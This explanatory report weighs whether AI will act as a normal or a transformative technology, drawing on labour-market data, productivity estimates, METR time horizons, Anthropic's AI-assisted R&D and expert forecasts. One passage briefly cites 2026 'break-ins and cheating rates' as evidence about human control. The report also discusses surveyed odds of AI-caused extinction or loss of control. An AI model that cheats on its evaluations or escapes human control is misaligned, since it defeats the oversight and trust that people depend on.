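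AI can write most of the code without running the research, because people may still choose the experiments and computing power may still limit them. But AI went from a novelty to routine use in coding in a few years. Kapoor and Narayanan think that AI improving itself would not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory, though they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI can improve itself.

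Other critics object to the word "normal". In the joint statement, Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, just as the Industrial Revolution led to most physical ones being automated. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that such a future shouldn't be called normal, because it is unclear what people would turn to once machines had replaced mental as well as physical labour. *AI is not normal technology* grants that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about how recognisable the labour market will be in 2035, but asks whether AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

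These critics have a point about the label. Karnofsky used "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so someone could accept both his definition and much of the normal-technology thesis. Kapoor and Narayanan differ from the people they criticise mainly over speed and control. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, calls their phrase a "rhetorical shrink ray" for grandiose claims. The two have said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have shown what they were arguing against.

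### Have the predictions held up?

Kapoor and Narayanan make two testable predictions. The first is that trained people, especially in teams and with simple software tools, will forecast political events such as elections about as well as AI. They reason that chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and that good human forecasters are already near that limit. The second is that AI will be no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

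*AI is not normal technology* argues that events have already disproved these predictions or soon will. Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* writer, sees no reason why evolution should have brought people to the limit of forecasting ability. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that human ability includes people's tools, and that better AI will often improve human performance too. This definition makes the prediction much harder to disprove, because a team that copied an AI's forecasts would tie with it. A fair contest would have to limit the human team to the "simple" tools of the original wording.

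Persuasion is even harder to test, because researchers can't ethically try to persuade volunteers to ruin themselves. In one experiment they discuss, the most an AI could talk people into was giving a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. That could mean that few people tried or that voters are stubborn, and it does not show how persuasive the best AI could be.

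The economy has so far behaved as they expected. In May 2026 Thompson agreed that growth was average, that unemployment was below 5 percent, and that employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable. But this evidence barely favors one camp over the other, because the joint statement predicted that the world would still look basically the same in early 2029.

Their expectations about what AI itself could do have proved less accurate. In 2025 they judged that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest, which is no longer true at the leading AI companies. Both camps also expected AI to remain mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long, until strong AGI arrived. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues criticised the announcement because the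 "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and Google had not released the code. Yet they accepted it as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. In their joint statement, the two camps also expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. In mathematics, that proved wrong within a year, when AI solved several famous open problems.

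Kapoor and Narayanan's case is weakened less by these misses than most forecasters' are, because the pair argue that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities improve quickly. Evidence against their view would have to come from how AI is used. They say they have seen no rapid adoption of AI for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, even where no rule forbids it. If hospitals, courts and banks handed such tasks to new AI systems within two or three years of their invention, the comparison with the electric motor would no longer hold.

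## What do jobs, productivity and AI capabilities show so far?

By late 2026 AI could do far more than it could when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the economy as a whole had changed little. The clearest sign of harm is in the hiring of young workers. This evidence does not yet show whether AI will be an ordinary technology or a transformative one, because both views imply similar figures for these early years.

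### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed American figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed group of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The three Stanford economists sorted occupations into five groups by how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks.

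They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent after November 2022, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10 percent in the other three. The widely quoted 19 percent is the gap between these two sets of occupations. If each set had started with 100 young workers, the exposed set would now have 89, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 in the other. Total employment in this age group fell by only 2 percent.

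The gap was 15 percent a year earlier, and more experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap comes from hiring, since young people in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them. Base pay has hardly diverged, though the data exclude bonuses and company shares.

So far AI seems to have spared people who already had jobs and hurt those looking for their first job. When AT&T automated its switchboards, the effect was almost the opposite. Women who already worked as operators suffered, while those who came of age later found other work.

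The best reason to suspect AI of reducing young people's employment is that the decline varies with how people use AI in different occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a sample of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate work that people mostly hand over to AI from work in which AI mostly helps them. Young people's employment fell in the occupations where people most often handed work over, but there was no such pattern in the occupations where AI most often helped. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce that difference.

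Jason Furman's *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) illustrates why junior staff might be the first to lose out. Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimates that AI could do 95 percent of the job he had there as a junior in the 1990s, which was mainly writing short analyses, memos and drafts. The chair's job consists largely of meetings, briefings and testimony to Congress, which AI can't do. Furman thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's 35 people did. But junior staff learn the senior jobs by doing the junior ones, so an employer that stops hiring them may run short of experienced people later.

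### Why the studies disagree

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the fall in young people's employment is not an early sign of AI taking jobs. One rival explanation is higher interest rates, which the US central bank began to raise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. When borrowing costs more, firms put off hiring, which first affects people without a job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates were the cause by controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to them. The gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI stayed at 18 percent. It also kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall. Interest rates therefore look like a minor cause at most, although the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and may not fit the office jobs that matter here.

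Education is harder to rule out. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, from 18 to 9 percent. Recent graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as lost teaching during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists were trying to measure. The payroll data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

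The exposed occupations had also boomed in 2020 and then lost ground before ChatGPT was released. By November 2022 they were back to about their relative position in 2018 and 2019. They then fell about 17 percentage points further, which a simple return to normal would not explain.

A more serious problem is that the payroll figures may not represent the whole country. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 percent in the ADP data for the same years. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Junior hiring at large employers has probably changed, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19 percent figure to all young Americans.

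Studies from elsewhere are also mixed. Researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in Britain, according to SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no fall in total headcount. A month later, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause there.

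The Canadian result also shows how much the findings depend on the comparison group. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew in the less exposed jobs, which widened the gap between those jobs and the exposed ones. If a weak economy had hurt both groups, the gap would have been smaller even if exposed workers had fared just as badly.

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab avoided this problem by looking at the whole job market. In 2025 they found that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when computers and the internet arrived. This is good evidence against sudden upheaval, but the comparison could easily miss a change limited to people in their early twenties, who make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample.

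Most of this research measures whether AI could do a job, not whether employers use it. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI on their use of chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the economists could rule out an average effect on pay or hours of more than 2 percent. But their data end in 2024, before many firms had AI agents.

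Brynjolfsson and colleagues list other difficulties with comparing firms that use AI to firms that don't. A firm that adopts AI early may have been growing faster anyway. A firm that doesn't use AI yet may have stopped hiring trainees because it expects to buy AI next year, or may be losing customers to a rival that already has it. AI would then have affected both firms, and comparing them would understate its effect.

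Exposure to AI is a poor guide to job losses because a job usually combines several tasks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that American hospitals can now choose from more than 500 approved AI imaging products, yet the country is short of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against the patient's history, judge how urgent each case is and sign the report. An ageing population also needs more scans.

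### Use and output

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. In a McKinsey survey published in August, 37 percent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

By contrast, the revenue of the leading AI companies is growing fast. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. These figures are compatible with McKinsey's if a minority of customers is spending much more each year. Customers who keep increasing their spending probably find AI useful, although some may be paying for experiments that they will later drop. Eightfold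 annual growth is unusual even from a small base, though no company can sustain it for long.

National productivity figures can't yet show much. Korinek and colleagues estimated that AI did or assisted with about 1.4 percent of all American work in mid-2026. If it raised productivity by 57 percent each time, as in their middle scenario, the gain would be

0.6 × 0.014 × 0.45 = 0.004,

or 0.4 percent more output from the same labour and capital. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT, that is about a tenth of a percentage point a year. US productivity growth often changes by a full percentage point from one year to the next, so economists could not pick out an effect of this size.

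A single year of productivity data is therefore weak evidence of whether AI is transforming the economy or ever will. GDP is also hard to interpret, because building data centres adds to it before anyone has done anything useful with them.

### How long a task can AI do?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their abilities by a "time horizon". It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Then it gives the same tasks to a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

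OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, meaning they could do software tasks that take a person about that long. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. If that continued until late 2027, models could do software tasks that take a person nearly seven weeks of work.

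The rate at which time horizons double seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of more than two. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some early progress was less impressive than it looked on METR's chart, but this does not apply to recent gains, which are all on much longer tasks.

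A bigger limitation is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions, a computer can usually mark the result, and the people who were timed doing them had no previous knowledge of the project. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who had worked on the same software for years might need much less time.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google for real research work inside those companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At a tenfold increase a year, a 33-fold gap is only a year and a half of progress, so the gap matters less than whether the horizon for real work is growing as fast as the one for tests.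 Naam thinks it isn't, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the pattern lasts, forecasts that rely on METR's chart are far too fast.

AI companies have improved their models largely by training them on problems with checkable answers, so other abilities would be expected to lag. Epoch AI found faster progress on several measures since 2024 but warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, but they rated the newest models' work on such tasks "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

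AI is also getting cheaper quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the AI Kokotajlo imagined, which cost $10,000 per hour of thought, would cost under $5 after three years. A high price may therefore keep AI out of a job for only a short time, though a lower price doesn't remove the other obstacles to adoption.

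### AI's share of AI research

Explosive growth would require AI to speed up research, and AI companies are the natural place to look for that first. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated how much of its own research and development Claude does. The company listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and graded each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work, and did none of it entirely alone.

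Claude also did the grading, so the exact figure is somewhat suspect. But grading errors alone probably don't explain a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months.

Leading a quarter of the work does not necessarily make research much faster. If Claude did that quarter instantly and everything else took as long as before, the company would finish its research only 35 percent faster. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa similarly argues, though some colleagues disagree, that when programming takes little effort, researchers can test more ideas but may not have more good ones.

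METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the overall speed of AI progress there. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute could not explain the difference (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration. Its estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the method, and the estimate was 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

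Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, which makes them more credible than a company's own announcement, but other researchers can't repeat the analysis.

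METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small experiment, gives some independent support. METR randomly assigned participants to either Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single, easily measured task, so it provides little evidence about how well AI helps people decide what to study.

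AI's growing role in its own development is the evidence so far that fits an ordinary technology least well. Engineers used steam engines to build better ones, but no steam engine took on a quarter of the design work within six months. Even if the pace of AI development doubled, that would not establish an accelerating loop, because the gains would have to keep outweighing the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

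### Why small effects fit both views

A technology that eventually changes everything can have small effects for years because it starts from almost nothing. Suppose AI's share of all work begins at the 1.4 percent estimated for mid-2026 and either grows by 30 percent a year or doubles every year. With the same productivity gain per use as before, the results are as follows.

| Years from mid-2026 | Share of work, slow | Gain in output, slow | Share of work, fast | Gain in output, fast |
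|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 1.1% | 22.4% | 6.0% |

After a year, output in the two futures differs by 0.3 percent, which an ordinary revision to the GDP figures could hide. After four years the gap is 5 percent. Neither future is transformative by then, but in the fast one AI would be doing or assisting with more than a fifth of all work, and that share would double again the next year.

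The lack of large changes in the 2026 statistics is therefore weak evidence against a transformation, but it isn't evidence for one either, since most technologies with small early effects never change the growth rate. Someone who sees every year of little change as the period just before a rapid rise can't be proved wrong, so it is fair to ask what they expect to see, and by when.

### What would tell the views apart?

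The break-ins and cheating rates of 2026 are better evidence about human control of AI than any figure on jobs or output. Economic measures could still show whether AI is spreading to most kinds of work and speeding up research.

The age of the workers affected is one of the earliest signs to watch. If AI replaces only simple junior tasks, the employment gap should stay among people in their early twenties, and new kinds of entry-level work should eventually appear. If AI is learning the harder parts of jobs, workers in their thirties and forties should begin to fall behind too. There is a hint of this among workers aged 26 to 30. Their employment is also lower in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, but the effect is less than half as large as for the youngest group.

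As long as output depends on tasks that machines can't do, the pay of nurses and electricians should rise relative to that of analysts and programmers. If pay fell in both kinds of work while output grew quickly, machines would probably be taking over those tasks as well. If pay fell only in office work, the effect would look much like earlier automation.

Labour's share of income would be harder to interpret. A fall of one percentage point could come from higher oil prices or weaker competition between firms. A fall of several points within a few years, along with fast growth and heavy investment in computing, would be hard to explain without AI.

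Shenk's test is whether discoveries begin to rise with computing power instead of the number of researchers. This could give the earliest warning of faster growth. AI companies have the figures on staff, computing power and results needed for this test, but they keep most of them secret.

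## What do economists, AI researchers and markets expect?

Most economists expect AI to raise growth a little and the American economy to remain recognisable in 2050, even if AI outdoes people at most tasks by 2030. AI researchers typically put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly bad outcome, at about 5 percent, though many put it far higher. Bond prices have shown little sign that investors expect either explosive growth or disaster. No forecaster has a track record of predicting changes on this scale, so their reasoning matters as much as their estimates.

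### What economists forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of economists. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers collected forecasts for the United States from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The questions took about eight hours to answer, and the economists earned $100 an hour, so the answers are more considered than those in most polls. But the researchers invited 4,866 experts and ended up with 121. Only two of the economists came from the group set aside for famous economists, such as Nobel laureates.

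Participants read descriptions of what AI might be able to do as cheaply and reliably as a person by the end of 2030. The descriptions covered what AI could do, whether or not anyone was using it. Participants then estimated the probability that a panel of experts would pick each description as the closest match to reality.

| Progress by 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
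|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; driving a taxi anywhere a person can | 47% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks, better than people; years of research in months or days | 14% |

Participants also forecast the economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario came true. These are the median answers for 2050.

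| | Latest figure | Economists, overall | Economists, if progress is rapid | AI experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Wealth owned by the richest tenth | 71% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Labour share of income | 55% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

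The economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent growth is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are closer to 2 percent. If progress is rapid, they expect the economy in 2050 to be 25 percent larger than in their overall forecast. In that case, the AI experts expect much faster growth than the economists do, but a lower income for the typical household, which fits their lower forecast for labour's share.

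No group's median forecast is anywhere near explosive growth. Most of the figures economists forecast under rapid AI progress also have precedents in the United States. Growth averaged about 4 percent from 1951 to 1973, fewer than 60 percent of adults were in the labour force in the 1960s, and the richest tenth owned 80 percent of wealth in the late 1930s. So even with AI that outdoes people at most tasks, the typical economist expects large changes of a familiar kind. The forecast fall in labour's share of income fits the old growth regime least well, because that share used to stay roughly constant.

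Some of the fall in the labour force would be due to the ageing of the population rather than AI. With slow AI progress, economists expect 59.2 percent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, which is 4.2 percentage points more than with rapid progress. Among 270 million adults, the difference is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million.

Economists were much less certain about the rapid scenario than these medians suggest. The typical economist saw an 80 percent chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1 and 7 percent. Their combined forecasts implied about a 14 percent chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults would be in the labour force that year, a level without precedent in modern American history.

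In their written explanations, economists most often said that new technology takes decades to raise productivity, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but less convincing reasons to expect growth of only 3.5 percent twenty years after AI has overtaken people at most tasks. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have stuck too closely to past trends because the survey displayed historical data prominently.

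The forecasts may also be out of date. In February 2026, a separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, though the panel had different members and its forecasts for the economy were nearly the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by May, experts and superforecasters on that panel expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier. These forecasts all predate AI's mathematical breakthroughs and METR's latest time horizons.

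### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares Acemoglu's small estimate of AI's effect on growth with much larger ones, up to the GATE model's 30 percentage points a year. (Ege Erdil, lead author of the GATE paper, does not expect 30 percent growth in the next ten years.) Cunningham, an economist at METR, concluded that the forecasters disagree about how capable AI will become but largely agree on the economics. The estimates partly support this, since Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect only a small share of tasks, while Korinek and Suh assumed for their high estimate that machines can do all of them.

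Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in a set of forecasts by cause. Suppose Ana and Ben both expect growth of 2 percent normally and 6 percent if AI progress is rapid. Ana thinks rapid progress is 10 percent likely and Ben thinks it is 50 percent likely, so their average forecasts are 2.4 and 4 percent. They disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. Now suppose they both think rapid progress is 20 percent likely and still expect 2 percent growth without it, but Ana expects it to bring 3 percent growth and Ben expects 10 percent. They then disagree only about how rapid progress would affect the economy, and their average forecasts are 2.2 and 3.6 percent.

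Ana and Ben may also be unsure of their own answers, which adds to the spread even where they agree. The spread in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 breaks down as follows.

| Cause of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
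| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economy therefore accounts for about fifty times as much of the spread as disagreement about AI. For the size of the labour force in 2050, disagreement about the economy accounts for 40 percent of the spread and disagreement about AI for 0.2 percent.

The 0.3 percent probably understates how much the dispute is about AI. The calculation combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario, so if two economists disagree about which of those is coming, their disagreement is counted as one about the economy. Disagreement about AI progress also has little effect on forecasts when economists expect even rapid progress to add little to growth. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds one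 percentage point to growth, the difference between 6.7 and 20 percent changes the growth forecast by only 0.13 points.

About two-thirds of the disagreement over growth within scenarios came from the scenarios with slow or moderate AI progress, where economists may also have been disagreeing about immigration or trade. But they also disagreed about the rapid-progress scenario, where the middle half of their forecasts for growth in 2030 ran from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, and the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ran from 3 to 6 percent. Agreeing on what AI can do would therefore not be enough to end the disagreement over growth.

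Cunningham has also reported that many economists, when asked to suppose that transformative AI has arrived, argue that it won't. The survey may show some of the same resistance, since participants who departed from the scenario descriptions most often assumed that robots would improve more slowly than described. Karger and colleagues take this shared habit as a sign that differing interpretations did not cause much of the disagreement. That is reasonable, but the habit could still have lowered everyone's forecasts, because economists who leave out capable robots put back the weak links that the rapid scenario was meant to remove.

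### A statement that sceptics could sign

In July 2026 many economists signed a statement that AI could have much larger effects. "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement organised by Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham, says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It mentions the risk of large-scale job losses and the chance of major gains in living standards. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study transformative AI and steer it "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

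More than 200 people had signed the statement when it came out on July 13, and nearly 2,000 had within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. The signers included economists as different as Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, and former officials such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo. Yoshua Bengio also signed and called it "highly plausible" that AI would drastically transform economies, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

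Acemoglu also signed, although his estimate of AI's effect is among the smallest. The two positions are consistent because the statement's forecasts all use "may" or "could", so someone who thought a transformation was 5 percent likely could agree with all of it. Signing commits even a sceptic to treating a change larger than the Industrial Revolution as a serious possibility and to wanting somebody to influence the direction of AI now, but not to a growth rate, a date or a particular law. The statement does not mention extinction or loss of control.

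Acemoglu was drawn to the idea of steering AI's development. He wrote that the industry's focus on AGI is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, and told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that AI needs to be redirected to benefit workers and society. This view is consistent with his expectation that AI companies will fail to build AGI.

The economist John Cochrane criticized the same part of the statement. He accepted that AI might have big effects and carry risks, but objected to policymakers acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Acemoglu and Cochrane therefore disagree about what governments can usefully do, and perhaps much less about AI's likely effects. The many prominent economists who signed the statement refuse to rule out a transformation, but we can't tell from their signatures how many expect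 one.

### How likely do experts think extinction is?

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high probabilities.

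Small changes in wording altered the answers. When the question named people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median rose to 10 percent. That makes little sense, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

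Wording mattered even more for dates. The researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but that they would be able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. This makes the survey a poor source of exact dates or probabilities. It is better evidence that many of the people who build AI take the danger seriously and that they disagree widely about its size.

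In June 2026, Decrypt's *Transformed, Not Terminated* reported that few AI researchers in a large, newer survey were worried about extinction, while many were worried about jobs. These results seem more reassuring, but they don't show how likely the researchers thought extinction was. A researcher who thought it was 5 percent likely might well be more worried about losing a job, and would be consistent with both surveys.

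Answers also depend on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard University, the audience gave a mean of 50.5 percent on a question adapted from Grace's. People who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most, and the adapted question also asked them to assume that AI development went unimpeded.

The best-known comparison of experts with superforecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast disasters up to 2100 and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading each other, but few of them changed their minds after months of argument. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause at 6 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent, according to the Longterm Wiki. The two groups differed most on AI, where the experts' median was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was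 about 0.4 percent.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as elections, where past frequencies are a good guide. There are no past frequencies for an AI takeover, so their forecasts of one could be biased. Experts know more about AI, but their forecasts could also be biased, because people who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers.

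By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to advances that then happened, compared with the experts' 24.6 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. This is a reason to trust superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could control AI, since someone can underestimate AI's progress and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

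Newer questions are hard to compare with the old ones. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Such a catastrophe might leave most people alive and in control. A permanent loss of control that killed no one would not count, although it would under Grace's wording.

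### What interest rates could reveal

In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish propose looking at long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Investors have more to lose from being wrong than survey respondents do, because their money is at stake. The three argue that real rates should rise if people expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be ten times richer in thirty years, and no reason to save if they expect to be dead by then. If many people held either expectation, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

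A standard formula for the real interest rate *r* is

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*.

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of spending per person, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1 percent, *γ* is 1, growth is 2 percent and nobody expects extinction, the interest rate is 3 percent. Growth of 10 percent would raise it to 11 percent. With 2 percent growth and a 3 percent yearly chance of extinction, it would be 6 percent.

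Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates have tended to be higher where people expect faster growth, as the formula implies. In early 2023 they argued that long-term rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI, whether good or bad, within about thirty years.

Interest rates, though, respond only weakly to small probabilities of transformative AI. Suppose a bond pays $100 in thirty years, but the money would be worthless to its owner if AI had by then made everyone either extremely rich or dead. A 10 percent chance of this makes the bond worth 10 percent less today, which raises its annual yield by about 0.35 percentage points. A 5 percent chance raises the yield by 0.17 points, which ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide. A 50 percent chance raises it by 2.3 points. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think a transformation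 is likely, but they are compatible with a risk as large as the typical AI researcher's estimate.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tracked US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if the releases had convinced investors that explosive growth or catastrophe was more likely. In a standard model, the fall means that investors came to expect slower growth or to see extreme outcomes as less likely.

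One objection is that a release is news only if it differs from what investors expected. A new model that was impressive but slightly disappointing could lower yields even if investors took the prospect of a transformation seriously. There were also few major releases in those two years, and bond prices respond to inflation and central banks in the same weeks. Prices may also understate the risk of extinction, because investors who bet on it could not collect if it happened. They would profit only if other investors became frightened while there was still time to sell.

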